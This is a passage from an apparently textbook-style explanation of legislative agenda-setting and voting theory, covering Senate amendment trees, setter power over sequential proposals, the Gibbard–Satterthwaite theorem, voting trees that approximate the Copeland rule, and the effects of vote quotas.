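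Leaders also use the full tree to bargain. They let senators offer amendments in exchange for agreeing that each amendment needs 60 votes. The amendment with 55 supporters then gets a vote but fails. Legislative Procedure traces the earliest documented agreement of this kind to the Congress of 1991–93. Such agreements became more frequent under the majority leaders Bill Frist and Harry Reid between 2005 and 2009, and by 2026 they were routine. Senators now deal with most amendments by unanimous consent, and leaders usually use the trees only to block amendments.

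Minority senators can respond by refusing to let the Senate begin debate on a bill. The majority must then invoke cloture, a procedure for limiting debate that normally takes 60 votes. In 2011 and again in 2013, the minority leader, Mitch McConnell, promised that Republicans would not routinely obstruct the start of debate, and Reid promised not to fill the tree routinely, but the agreement did not last. Legislative Procedure attributes part of the growth in obstruction to closed amendment trees, because minority senators have little reason to help bring up a bill that they cannot amend. That explanation is plausible, but the fact that the two practices grew together does not show which caused the other.

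The Senate could take away the leader's priority, but Legislative Procedure argues that a presiding officer could ignore such a rule, leaving senators to appeal afterwards. It instead proposes adding a sentence to Rule XV, which governs amendments, to bar any senator from calling up more than one amendment until every other senator has had the chance to call one up.

The sentence would stop a leader from filling the tree alone. It might not stop several allies from filling it with one amendment each, since none of them would have called up more than one. According to Legislative Procedure, the rule is meant to prevent any senator from shutting others out in advance, and rulings by the presiding officer should settle ambiguities. The rule's effect would therefore depend on those rulings, and on whether a majority upheld them when they weakened its own leader.

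## What if the setter also chooses the proposals?

A Senate leader who fills the amendment tree decides what the chamber votes on, as well as the order. Models of this wider power start from a default, the policy that stays in force unless the voters replace it. In each round, the setter puts a proposal against the default, and the winner becomes the new default. After a fixed number of rounds, the final default takes effect. The policies she can get voters who look ahead to accept depend on whether she must announce every proposal at the start or can choose each one after seeing the previous vote.

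### A list announced in advance

Suppose the default in the four-policy example is z, which the setter likes least. Sincere voters would let her replace z with y, y with x, and x with her favourite, w. Voters who look ahead would not let her reach w, because z covers w and the limit that Shepsle and Weingast found for fixed lists therefore rules it out.

She gets her best result, x, by proposing x first and y second. The winner of the first vote, x or z, then faces y, which loses to x but beats z. In the first vote, the voters are therefore effectively choosing between x and y, and voters 1 and 2 prefer x. Voter 1 likes z best, but supporting it would leave her with y, her last choice.

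The same plan works for any policy that beats an intermediate policy which in turn beats the default. The setter proposes the policy she wants and lists the intermediate one after it. Voters then know that if they keep the default, the intermediate policy will replace it. Ali and colleagues show that with a fixed list, she can obtain only the default and policies one or two victories away from it. From z, policy x is two victories away and w is three, so she can obtain x but not w. If the default were y, she could obtain w by proposing w and then x.

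### Proposals made one at a time

Ali and colleagues study a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the votes so far. This gives her more flexibility, but she can no longer commit to a proposal that she won't want to make later. With three rounds, the same voters and the same default, she gets w.

In the last round, voters compare the proposal with the default, so the setter proposes her favourite among the policies that beat the default. A default of z is therefore replaced by y, y by x, and x by w. If the default is already w, she leaves it in place.

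Now suppose two rounds remain. If the default is y, the setter proposes x. Passing it makes w the final outcome and rejecting it makes x the final outcome, so voters 1 and 3 pass it. If the default is z, she proposes y. Passing it leads to x and rejecting it leads to y, so voters 1 and 2 pass it.

With three rounds left and z as the default, she proposes y, and the voting goes as follows:

| Round | Vote | Result if the proposal passes | Result if it fails | Voters in favour |
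|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y against z | w | x | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | x against y | w | x | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | w against x | w | x | 1 and 3 |

The setter would put the same proposals to sincere voters. All of them pass in both cases, but with different majorities. Voter 1 first votes for y, her last choice, over z, her first choice. Voter 3 then votes for x, her last choice, over y, her first choice.

All three voters prefer z to w, and z was in force when they started. They could keep it by rejecting three proposals in a row, but in the last round voters 2 and 3 would break any promise to do so, because they prefer y to z. In another equilibrium, the setter proposes w at once instead of moving gradually, and voters 1 and 3 accept it because rejecting it would lead to x.

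The choice between the amendment and successive procedures no longer matters to the setter. Suppose that accepting a proposal ends the voting, as under the successive procedure. In the last round she would get y. A majority prefers x to y, so she could get x in the second round. A majority also prefers w to x, so she can get w in the first. Ali and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds for any preferences and for a wide class of rules about when debate ends.

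Congress votes on the status quo last, but Ali and colleagues point out that each round of their model can represent a separate bill, with its own amendments and its own final vote against existing law. A legislature can pass several such bills setting policy for the same future date before that date arrives. For example, the American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to expire in 2010, but Congress first extended them to 2012.

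### When the setter always has a next step

The setter succeeds in this example because she can improve on every policy except her favourite. Both she and a majority prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x. Ali and colleagues call a problem manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, she and a majority both strictly prefer some other policy.

Their main theorem assumes a finite number of policies, m, and strict preferences. If there are at least m − 1 rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy from every default and in every equilibrium if and only if the problem is manipulable. An equilibrium here requires that nobody could gain by changing her plan at any point, and that each voter votes as if her vote decided the result.

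The proof extends the calculation above. Suppose a given number of rounds would turn the default into p. If the setter has one more round, voters know that rejecting her first proposal leads to p, so a majority will accept a proposal that leads to something it prefers to p. The extra round therefore lets her replace p with her favourite among the policies that beat it. Each replacement makes her better off, so she never returns to an earlier policy, and there can be at most m − 1 replacements.

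Three voters with different preferences show what happens when the condition fails:

- Voter 1: x, w, y, z
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: z, w, y, x

The setter still ranks the policies w, x, y, z, and the default is still z. Policy x is now a Condorcet winner, so she can't replace it with w, the only policy she likes better. If z reaches the last round, she will propose x, and it will pass. Voters expect this and reject any earlier proposal that would lead to w, so she gets x however many rounds there are.

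The setter would do better here with a fixed list. She could announce w followed by y, leaving x off. In the second vote w would beat y, but z would lose to y, so the first vote effectively decides between w and y. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w, so they vote for it. Without a binding list this plan fails, because nobody believes she would propose y in the second round when x would also pass. Ali and colleagues have an example that works the same way. Choosing proposals one at a time is therefore not always an advantage, and manipulability may well fail when there are few policies.

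### Three or more dimensions

Manipulability is much more common when policies can vary continuously. Ali and colleagues assume that each person prefers policies closer to her ideal policy in straight-line distance. With three dimensions, the problem is manipulable if no four ideal policies, counting the setter's, lie in one plane. With more than three, this condition must hold for every choice of three dimensions. Almost all combinations of ideal policies meet it.

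We can illustrate this by adding a third budget to the earlier committee example. Members A, B and C have the ideals (0, 0, 0), (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0), so none of them wants to change the third budget. The setter wants to add 10 to it and leave the other two unchanged, so her ideal is (0, 0, 10). The table again gives squared distances from each ideal.

| Policy | A | B | C | Setter | Members who prefer it to the one above |
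|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0) | 18 | 58 | 58 | 118 | starting point |
| (3, 0, 2) | 13 | 53 | 113 | 73 | A and B |
| (0, 1, 3) | 10 | 110 | 90 | 50 | A and C |
| (3, 4, 6) | 61 | 101 | 81 | 41 | B and C |
| (3, 0, 7) | 58 | 98 | 158 | 18 | A and B |
| (0, 1, 7) | 50 | 150 | 130 | 10 | A and C |

She might not actually make these proposals, but they show how she can keep finding changes that make two members better off. By the end, the third budget has risen by 7 and every member is worse off than at the start.

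The general proof shows how to find such an improvement from any policy other than the setter's ideal. We start with the plane through the current policy at right angles to the direction of her ideal. A short step within this plane makes her only slightly worse off, because her loss grows with the square of the step's length. Next, we mark the point in the plane nearest to each member's ideal and draw a line through the current policy and one of these points.

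At most one other member's point can lie on this line, since otherwise four ideals would lie in one plane. With n members, at least (n − 1)/2 of the points therefore lie on one side of the line. A short step to that side, angled slightly towards the chosen member's point, benefits that member and everyone on that side, who together form a majority. If the setter also tilts the step slightly towards her own ideal, she gains too, and the majority still benefits if the tilt is small enough.

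This can fail with fewer dimensions. In one dimension, the setter can't improve on any policy between the median voter's ideal and her own. In two dimensions, manipulability fails whenever her ideal lies outside the area the voters' ideals enclose. A setter who faces a two-dimensional question may therefore gain by reopening a third issue, even one the legislature has already settled exactly as she wanted.

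The contrast with a fixed list is sharpest when the voters nearly agree. The yolk is then small, so a fixed list can't take policy far from the default. A setter who proposes in real time can still approach her ideal, however far it is from everyone else's, but she may need a great many rounds. For continuous policies, the theorem guarantees only that some finite number of rounds brings her as close as she likes. In the budget example, her squared distance falls from 118 to 10 in five steps, but no proposal that two members prefer to (0, 1, 7) would bring it below 8. If the legislature has time for only a few bills, she could end up well short of her ideal.

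### Side payments

The setter needs fewer rounds to get what she wants when the group is dividing money. Suppose three voters and the setter are dividing 100 dollars, and each cares only about her own share. If any voter has some of the money, the setter can propose to take it and divide it among everyone else, so the problem is manipulable. Ali and colleagues prove that under simple majority rule, she needs at most three rounds to take everything.

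| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Voters 1 and 2 accept the first proposal, although it takes 40 dollars from voter 1 and gives voter 2 nothing. If they rejected it, the remaining two rounds would still leave both with nothing. They are indifferent, so the result depends on how indifferent voters vote. The theorem assumes that a voter who faces the same tie twice votes the same way both times.

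Without this assumption, the setter may get less. Suppose that indifferent voters accept proposals only in the last two rounds and otherwise keep the default. Voter 3 then keeps her 20 dollars, and the setter gets only 80, however many rounds there are. The setter can't buy an extra vote early with a small payment, because voters know that she could take it back later. The assumption about ties seems reasonable, but it matters a good deal here because voters who have already lost everything don't care whether the setter gets the last 20 dollars. In the four-policy example, no voter is indifferent between any two policies, so the problem does not arise.

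Adding side payments to any other policy question makes it manipulable too. The setter benefits from being able to offer a payment if voters reject her plan, even if she doesn't have to pay anyone in equilibrium. When the proposals are public projects whose costs and benefits she can assign freely, she gets the legislature to build all of them, including those that cost more than they are worth, and she keeps the benefits while the voters bear the costs.

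### Why a deadline matters

In all these cases, everyone knows which round is the last. Without a fixed last round, the setter loses much of her power. *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010) studies a single setter who can almost always make another proposal. In *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014), voting continues until nobody is able or willing to amend the default.

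The four-policy example shows why. If w becomes the default, the setter will keep it. If x becomes the default, she will replace it with w. If y becomes the default, it will stay, because a majority prefers y to w and will therefore reject both w and x, which would lead to w. If z becomes the default, the best she can get is y.

| Default | One round | Two rounds | Three or more rounds | Fixed list | No deadline |
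|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w | w | y |
| z | y | x | w | x | y |

With one round left, the setter can replace y with x because she cannot amend x afterwards. Without a deadline, voters know that she would then replace x with w, so they refuse x, and she ends up worse off than if she could make only one proposal.

To find the policies that last, we start with the setter's favourite and cross out every policy that both she and a majority like less than it. We then repeat this with her next favourite among those that remain, and so on. In the example, w eliminates x but not y, and y eliminates z, which leaves w and y. With strict preferences, the setter gets her favourite among the surviving policies that beat the default, or the default itself if it survives and she prefers it.

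Diermeier and Fong use a legislature of three members dividing ten indivisible dollars. The first member is the setter and also votes. The default division is 3, 3 and 4. If the setter can make only one proposal, she offers 7, 3 and 0, and the second member, who loses nothing, accepts. If the setter can make further proposals after one passes, the second member rejects that offer. Once it passed, the third member would have nothing left to lose, so the setter could win that member's vote for 10, 0 and 0, and the second member would lose everything. The setter therefore has to settle for 4, 3 and 3.

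The two members protect each other without making a deal. Each knows that the setter would use the other's vote against her if a small share were enough to win it. In this three-member problem, every lasting division gives the two members equal shares. Indifferent members support the setter's proposals, which ought to help the setter, but she still gets less than she would with one round.

This result assumes that the money comes in indivisible units and that members' plans depend only on the current default and involve no randomising. Diermeier and Fong note that if the setter can randomise her proposals, there are also equilibria in which she eventually gets everything. They argue that these equilibria disappear if the legislature must first agree to discuss a policy.

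Ali and colleagues assume that there are finitely many policies and that preferences are strict. They prove that adding a finite number of rounds never hurts the setter, but that having no deadline is never better for her than having one round. She may therefore want to create a deadline, for instance by attaching her proposal to a bill that raises the government's debt limit.

The two kinds of model suit different decisions. A year's budget has to be settled before the year is over, while a pension programme usually continues until someone changes it. A session may also end at a time nobody knows in advance, but this uncertainty protects voters only if it lasts until nearly the end. If members learn early enough which round will be the last, the results for a fixed deadline apply from then on. When the setter is dividing money, three rounds' notice is enough.

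### Agendas that several people build

Many bodies let more than one person make proposals. Anesi and Seidmann allow any number of proposers, who take turns in a fixed order. They mention the Council of Ministers of the European Union, which reaches more than 80 per cent of its decisions without a final vote.

In their model, a member can be worse off if she gains the right to propose, because any coalition that now includes a proposer may be able to overturn a policy she would have liked to keep. A coalition may also replace the default and end up with a policy that all its members like less. A chair who controls the order of proposers can affect the result only through the order that applies at the initial default. If preferences are strict and there is only one set of lasting policies, a chair who also makes proposals can do no better than to propose last.

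Dutta and colleagues define an equilibrium for building an agenda that does not depend on who proposes when. They study voting rules that never choose a Pareto-dominated alternative. Under any such rule, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as if every alternative had to be on the agenda. Under the amendment procedure, these outcomes form the Banks set.

In the four-policy example, this means w can't win. A single setter could get voters who look ahead to choose w by leaving z off the agenda and using the order y, w, x. If others can add proposals, any of the three voters would gain by putting z at the front, because z would then win and all three prefer it to w. The theorem does not cover the successive procedure, under which voters who look ahead can end up with w even when z is on the agenda. Letting everyone add proposals therefore removes the power to keep good alternatives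 off the agenda, but whoever controls the order may still have several results to choose from.

In *Endogenous voting agendas* (2006), John Duggan modelled members who first build an agenda and then vote on it with foresight. He proved that such a process has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, so majority cycles do not rule out a definite prediction.

Sometimes members care whether a question comes up at all. In *A Shut Mouth Catches No Flies*, Barberà and Gerber consider a set of issues, each with two possible positions. The group can adopt either position or leave the issue off the agenda, and an omitted issue is part of the result because it remains undecided. If nothing else changes, every voter wants a vote on an issue where her side will win and would rather avoid one where it will lose. Barberà and Gerber use the equilibrium of Dutta and colleagues to determine which issues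 reach a vote.

Alternatives may also be candidates who can refuse to stand. Take the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Under the amendment procedure with the order a, b, c, voters who look ahead choose b. If c withdraws, a beats b and wins. So c gains by withdrawing if she prefers a to b.

This also happens under other voting procedures. *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) considers elections with at least three potential candidates, none of whom votes. It proves that any procedure that always elects a unanimous favourite will sometimes give a losing candidate a reason to withdraw, unless a single voter dictates the result.

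### Strategic votes that look sincere

When members choose the proposals themselves, it can be hard to tell from their votes whether they look ahead. Austen-Smith (1987), in *Sophisticated Sincerity*, considered a legislature that uses the amendment procedure, sets its own agenda and knows everyone's preferences. He proved that members who vote strategically on the resulting agenda cast the same votes as sincere members would.

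This can happen when each alternative on the agenda beats all those after it. On the agenda y, z, w, for example, y beats z and w, and z beats w. Whichever of y and z wins the first vote will also win the second. A vote for y is therefore a vote for y as the final result, so a member who looks ahead has no reason to vote against her preference, even though the setter chose the proposals strategically.

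Members of a legislature may therefore be looking ahead even if all their recorded votes look sincere. This makes foresight harder to measure from voting records, as does the difficulty of finding out what members really prefer.

The equivalence does not hold for every way of choosing proposals. When the setter in the four-policy example announces x and then y against the default z, voter 1 supports x in the first vote even though she likes z best. Anyone who knew her ranking could tell that she was voting strategically.

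## Can any sequential procedure be proof against manipulation?

Every procedure described so far rewards manipulation for at least some combinations of preferences. A legislature could look for a procedure in which no member ever gains by voting strategically, or one in which the order of the votes never changes the result. If it can have neither, it could still look for a voting tree that reliably chooses an alternative with broad majority support.

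### Voting without guessing

Farquharson called a procedure straightforward for a voter if she has a plan that serves her at least as well as any other, whatever the other voters do. Game theorists call such a plan a dominant strategy. A voter who has one doesn't need to know what the others want or how they will vote.

A single vote between two alternatives is straightforward for everyone. With three alternatives, whether voting is straightforward depends on the voter's ranking. In Rasch's parliament, members vote between the government's bill and the amended bill, and then between the winner and the status quo. The reformers like the amended bill best and the status quo least. Suppose their votes decide the first round. The reformers should vote for the amended bill if the government would support it against the status quo, but for the government's bill if the government would join the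 conservatives in rejecting the amended one, so no plan is best in both cases.

A voter can be sure how to vote if the worst result that could follow from one vote is at least as good for her as the best that could follow from the other. Suppose the agenda is a, b, c. Under the successive procedure, approving a leads to a, and rejecting it leads to b or c. The procedure is therefore straightforward for anyone who ranks a first or last, which covers four of the six possible rankings. Under the amendment procedure, a vote for a leads to a or c, and a vote for b leads to b or c. Only voters who rank c in the middle can be sure how to vote, which covers two of the six rankings.

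The order of the votes also matters. Under the rankings assumed earlier for Pliny's Senate, each of the three camps ranked death either first or last, so a first vote on death would have been straightforward for all of them. If the Senate had voted on banishment first, the supporters of acquittal and the supporters of death, who both ranked banishment second, would have had to guess what would happen next.

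### The theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite

In 1961, Farquharson and the philosopher Michael Dummett conjectured that no voting procedure of any interest is straightforward for every voter. Allan Gibbard proved it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). His theorem covers any procedure in which the participants' strategies determine the result without chance. If at least three results are possible and every participant has a dominant strategy for every ranking she might hold, then one participant is a dictator, who can bring about any of the possible results whatever the others do.

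Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a closely related result, published in 1975, for rules under which each voter submits a ranking. If at least three alternatives can win and no voter ever gains by submitting a false ranking, the rule always chooses one particular voter's favourite among the alternatives that can win. This result is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Gibbard's theorem covers strategies of any kind, so it applies to every voting tree with three or more possible results. Under simple majority rule with at least three voters, no voter is a dictator, because the others can outvote her, so some voter must lack a dominant strategy for some ranking of the alternatives. Adding rounds, repeating alternatives or rearranging the tree can't change this.

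The theorem does not establish how often a voter will be in this position, or whether she will know enough to take advantage of it. It is consistent with the finding that backward induction gives a single result, because a sophisticated voter's plan has to be good only against others who also look ahead. She also needs to know the majority relation to find that plan, whereas a dominant strategy would not require this knowledge.

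Foresight also leaves voters with a reason to deceive each other. In the four-policy example, the order z, y, x, w leads to y under the amendment procedure if everyone looks ahead. Voter 1 ranks the policies z, w, x, y, so this is her worst result. Suppose she convinces the others that she prefers x to w. They now expect x to beat w in a final vote, which changes the whole calculation:

| | What the others know or believe | If z wins the first vote | If y wins the first vote | Votes for z in the first vote |
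|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 is honest | w would beat x | z | y | voter 1 |
| Voter 1 deceives them | x would beat w | z | x | voters 1 and 3 |

Voter 3 likes x least, so she now supports z to stop x from winning. Policy z survives the next two votes, and voter 1 gets her favourite. Voter 1 votes for z every time, as she would if she were voting sincerely. Her lie concerns a contest between x and w that never takes place, so nobody can detect it.

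Each way around the theorem gives up one of its conditions. A procedure can be straightforward if voters hold only certain kinds of rankings, for instance because they all place the alternatives on the same left–right scale. A committee could also introduce chance by drawing two alternatives by lot and holding one majority vote between them. Nobody would gain by voting against her preference, and the draw would treat all the alternatives equally.

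In the four-policy example, y and z would each win with probability 1/3, and w and x each with probability 1/6. The committee would choose w in one draw out of six, although every voter prefers z. Gibbard showed in 1977 that such outcomes are hard to avoid. If voters can never gain by submitting a false ranking under a rule that uses chance, the rule must be a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule: those that allow only two alternatives to win, and those that depend on only one voter's ranking.

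### When the order makes no difference

A legislature that tolerates strategic voting may still want to keep the chair from influencing the result. Barberà and Gerber call a procedure nonmanipulable for given preferences if it produces the same result under every order of the alternatives. They prove that, when voters look ahead, the amendment and successive procedures are each nonmanipulable if and only if there is a Condorcet winner.

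The formulas for the two procedures already give most of the proof. A Condorcet winner wins under every order. Conversely, an alternative that wins under every order must win when it comes last, and only a Condorcet winner can win in that position.

The proof also gives a suspicious member who knows the majority relation a simple way to test whether the order of the agenda mattered. She moves the winning alternative to the end of the agenda and works out whether it would still win. If so, every order would have produced the same winner, and if not, the chair could have changed the outcome by choosing a different order.

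When voters are sincere, the first place is the hardest to win from. An alternative that comes first must beat every other alternative under the amendment procedure. Under the successive procedure, with the usual definition of sincerity, a majority must rank it above all the others at once. An alternative that a majority ranks first also wins from any later place, because no majority can rank an earlier alternative above it. The conditions for the order to make no difference are therefore as follows:

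| Procedure | Sincere voters | Voters who look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | there is a Condorcet winner | there is a Condorcet winner |
| Successive | a majority ranks the same alternative first | there is a Condorcet winner |

With three voters, three alternatives and all rankings equally likely, there is a Condorcet winner in about 94 per cent of cases, but at least two voters share a first choice in only 78 per cent. Under the successive procedure, foresight therefore protects voters from manipulation by the chair in some cases where sincere voting would not.

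### Why no tree can treat all alternatives equally

One might hope that some other voting tree would make the order harmless even without a Condorcet winner. A cycle of three alternatives is enough to rule this out. Suppose that three voters have these rankings:

- Voter 1: a, b, c
- Voter 2: b, c, a
- Voter 3: c, a, b

If we rename a as b, b as c, and c as a, voter 1's ranking becomes b, c, a, which was voter 2's. Voter 2 now has voter 3's old ranking, and voter 3 has voter 1's. The committee still holds the same three rankings, so a procedure that treats voters equally must choose the same alternative as before. But if it also treats alternatives equally, it must choose a different one, because the winner has been renamed too. Therefore, no procedure that always chooses a single winner can treat both voters and alternatives equally.

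Renaming the alternatives in a voting tree means moving them to different places. Suppose b takes a's place, c takes b's, and a takes c's. The majority relation is unchanged, with a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a, so a tree that selected a now selects b. Repeating the move makes it select c. A setter who can assign the alternatives to places can therefore obtain any of the three, whatever the tree's design. Adding alternatives that lose to all three doesn't prevent this, because they can never win.

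Horan notes that a rule with a single winner can treat both voters and alternatives equally only for certain numbers of each, such as five voters and three alternatives. Five voters can't divide into equal groups of two or three, so renaming the alternatives always changes the collection of rankings, and a rule that uses the full rankings can select a different winner to match. A voting tree can't treat the alternatives equally when voters look ahead, because its result depends only on the majority relation, and five voters can produce a majority cycle that some renamings leave unchanged.

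May used equal treatment of alternatives as one of the conditions that single out majority rule for two alternatives. Agendas with more than two alternatives can still satisfy his other conditions. They treat voters equally because each vote counts the same. Horan proves that under simple agendas, rising in a voter's ranking never makes the winner lose, so these agendas also meet May's condition of positive responsiveness.

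This is easiest to see when each alternative appears only once in the tree. The winner's opponents then come from other branches, so its own strength doesn't affect which ones it meets. If it beat them before it rose in the ranking, it still beats them afterwards. Horan shows that the argument extends to all simple agendas, even those in which alternatives appear several times.

Under positive responsiveness, a voter can't make an alternative win by pretending to like it less than she does. Voter 1 lied differently in the four-policy example, keeping z at the top of her ranking and switching two policies below it.

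### Which rules a tree can produce

If every tree must favour some alternatives, a legislature might at least want one that favours strong alternatives over weak ones. Theorists have therefore studied trees of any size, in which the same alternative can appear many times. When voters look ahead, a tree gives one result for each majority relation, and the tree implements a rule if its result always agrees with that rule.

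Under McKelvey and Niemi's backward induction, the result must belong to the top cycle. Hervé Moulin identified a further limit in *Choosing from a tournament* (1986). Suppose a legislature is considering two proposals, a and b, and two versions of a third, p₁ and p₂. Proposal a beats both versions, both versions beat b, and b beats a, so all four are in the top cycle. A rule that chooses a if p₁ beats p₂, and b if p₂ beats p₁, always chooses from the top cycle, but no tree can implement it.

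We can see why by working back through any tree twice, once for each result of the contest between p₁ and p₂. The two versions get the same result as each other against a, and also against b. So if a wins a vote in one case, it wins the same vote in the other, and likewise for b. If one of the versions wins a vote in one case, one of them also wins it in the other, though perhaps not the same one. Changing the result between p₁ and p₂ therefore can't switch the winner from a to b.

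Moulin called a group like p₁ and p₂ an adjacent set, and later writers call it a component. All its members have the same majority results against each alternative outside it. If only the contests within a component change, a winner from outside it still wins, and a winner from inside can be replaced only by another member.

In 1996, Sanjay Srivastava and Michael Trick worked out when a single tree can give a rule's choices for two given majority relations. Horan, in *Implementation by Agenda Voting*, extended this to a general result by showing that a rule based on the majority relation can be implemented if and only if, for every two majority relations, some tree gives the rule's choices for both.

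With four alternatives, for example, there are 64 possible majority relations and 2,016 pairs of them. If each pair has a tree that works for it, even a different tree each time, the theorem guarantees that a single tree works for all 64. The conditions for a pair are often weak. If the two majority relations have different top cycles, then for any member of the first cycle and any member of the second, some tree selects the former under the first relation and the latter under the second. The same is true if the top cycles contain the same alternatives but have a different overall structure. Most of the restrictions concern changes within a component, as in the example with p₁ and p₂.

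The proof relies on joining two trees with a new opening vote, in which members choose between them. The result is whichever of the two trees' results the majority prefers. Horan uses a theorem from algebra to show that repeating this step eventually produces the required tree. The proof does not construct the tree, which may be very large.

### The alternative with the most victories

The Copeland rule is a natural way to choose a strong alternative. It elects one that beats the largest number of others, and such an alternative is never covered. If a tree implemented the rule, the agenda setter could at most choose among the alternatives tied for the most victories.

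With four alternatives, the tree for voting on two bylaws does this. It is structured like a knockout competition, with two semi-finals and a final, so the winner beats at least two others. A Condorcet winner would beat all three others and win anyway. If there isn't one, no alternative can beat more than two.

According to *A New Perspective on Implementation by Voting Trees*, by Fischer, Procaccia and Samorodnitsky, Moulin proved that voting trees can't implement the Copeland rule with eight or more alternatives, and Srivastava and Trick later showed that they can with up to seven.

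The nine alternatives form three groups of three, A, B and C. Every member of A beats every member of B, every member of B beats every member of C, and every member of C beats every member of A. Within each group, the three alternatives form a cycle. Each alternative therefore beats four others, three in another group and one in its own.

Any tree has to choose one of the nine. Suppose it chooses a member of A. Now change one contest in group B, so that one of its members beats the other two:

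| Group | Victories of its three members before | Victories afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

The Copeland rule now selects the member of B with five victories. But B is a component, and only a contest within it has changed, so the tree still chooses the same member of A. If the tree had originally chosen a member of B or C, we could have changed a contest within one of the other groups instead.

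The shortfall is greater with larger groups. If each group has k members, where k is odd, the tree's choice can have as few as (3k − 1)/2 victories when another alternative has 2k − 1. The ratio is 80 per cent for k = 3 and approaches 75 per cent as k grows. Fischer and colleagues conclude that, on long lists, no tree can guarantee much more than three quarters of the highest number of victories.

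### How close trees can come

With 1,024 alternatives, some alternative must beat at least 512 others, because the average number of victories is 511.5. An ordinary knockout guarantees far less. It has ten rounds, so the winner beats at least ten others but may beat no more. In 2012, Jennifer Iglesias, Nathaniel Ince and Po-Shen Loh constructed a voting tree that guarantees the winner about √(2n) victories when the number of alternatives, n, is large. For 1,024 alternatives, this formula gives about 45.

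Hulett (2019), in *Single-Elimination Brackets Fail to Approximate Copeland Winner*, reports the much stronger result that some tree guarantees a winner with at least two thirds of the highest number of victories. The proof shows only that such a tree exists. Long and Wagner (2019), in *The performance guarantee of randomized perfect voting trees*, treat the construction by Iglesias and her colleagues as the best known, perhaps because they overlooked the existence proof or counted only trees that someone has described. According to Hulett, the best possible guarantee for long lists lies between two thirds and three quarters.

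Choosing the tree by lottery can raise the limit. Fischer and colleagues show that the winner's average number of victories still can't be guaranteed to exceed about five sixths of the highest number for any alternative. They also construct a lottery that guarantees about half. Its trees have the same shape as those of the successive procedure, but the agenda is long and each place on it goes to a randomly drawn alternative, so the same alternatives appear repeatedly.

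We work back from the end of such an agenda, comparing the current result with one random alternative after another and keeping whichever the majority prefers. Alternatives that few others beat tend to survive longer. In the four-policy example, the probabilities of being the result settle at 40 per cent for y, 30 for z, 20 for x and 10 for w. On average, the result beats 1.7 of the other policies, and none of the four beats more than two.

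Fischer and colleagues use only trees in which every alternative appears, so a Condorcet winner always wins. Hulett points out that drawing the winner by lot also guarantees one half, but a simple draw can pass over a Condorcet winner.

The winner of a knockout with random places has to survive many rounds, but this doesn't guarantee that it beats a large share of the other alternatives. Fischer and colleagues found that very tall random knockouts, in which alternatives can appear many times, may perform badly, but they hoped that a carefully chosen height would work. Long and Wagner showed that increasing the height indefinitely can't guarantee the winner any fixed share of the possible victories for every number of alternatives. Hulett then ruled out good guarantees for all sufficiently large random knockouts. Even if each alternative appears only once, the number of victories the winner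 is guaranteed, as a share of the highest number any alternative has, shrinks towards zero as the number of alternatives grows.

Cycles again cause the trouble. Suppose that the alternatives fall into three groups, and that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In a very large random knockout, A starts with 40 per cent of the places, and B and C with 30 per cent each. After three rounds, A has about 33 per cent, B has 25 and C has 42. C has gained because it beats A, which was the largest group at the start. Later, B will gain at C's expense, and then A will gain at B's.

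These swings grow until one group holds almost all the places, and then the next group replaces it. The winner therefore depends heavily on which round is the last. The winner may come from a small group whose members beat only another small group and some of each other.

None of these trees is realistic for a parliament, which would have to vote on the same bill again and again, but they show how much repeated majority votes between two options could achieve in principle. Horan notes that other multi-stage procedures can implement a wider range of rules. However, many rely on artificial devices, such as threatening everyone with a bad outcome or having participants compete to name the highest number. Ordinary agendas need no such devices, which may be one reason they are so common.

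## Can a different quota or a fixed ordering rule protect the result?

No voting tree makes the order harmless for every combination of preferences. A legislature could instead keep its usual procedure and change the quota, the number of votes a proposal needs to win a stage. It could also limit the chair's choice of order, for example by requiring the most extreme proposals to come first.

### What changes when the quota changes

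With an odd number of voters, exactly one side of each vote reaches a simple majority. Under any other quota, both sides may have enough support, or neither may. Suppose three of five voters prefer a to b. With a quota of four, neither alternative has enough support, and with a quota of two, both do.

The rules therefore need a convention for such cases, which writers on voting loosely call ties. Barberà and Gerber let the earlier alternative win if it reaches the quota and the later one win otherwise. This resembles legislative practice, where existing law comes last and stays in force unless enough members vote to replace it.

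Under this convention, an agenda setter may have power even when there are only two alternatives. With a quota of three, alternative *a* wins in either order. With a quota of four, the alternative that comes last wins, and with a quota of two, the one that comes first wins.

For the order to make no difference, one alternative must reach the quota against each of the others, and none of the others may reach the quota against it. With n voters and a quota of q, it therefore needs at least q votes and at least n + 1 − q votes in every comparison. With five voters, this means:

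| Quota | Votes it needs against each other alternative |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 or 4 | 4 |
| 1 or 5 | 5 |

Barberà and Gerber prove that, when voters look ahead, both the amendment and the successive procedure are safe from manipulation by the setter if and only if such an alternative exists. This condition is easiest to meet under simple majority, so any preferences that leave the setter powerless under another quota also leave her powerless under simple majority, but the reverse is not true.

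### No quota is always best

Once the setter does have a choice of results, simple majority loses this advantage. Barberà and Gerber show this with five voters and three alternatives:

- Two voters: z, y, x
- Two voters: y, x, z
- One voter: x, z, y

Four voters prefer y to x, three prefer z to y, and three prefer x to z. The next table gives the winner under the amendment procedure for each order and quota when voters look ahead.

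| Order | Quota 1 | Quota 2 | Quota 3 | Quota 4 | Quota 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | y | x | z | z |
| x, z, y | x | y | z | y | y |
| y, x, z | y | y | x | z | z |
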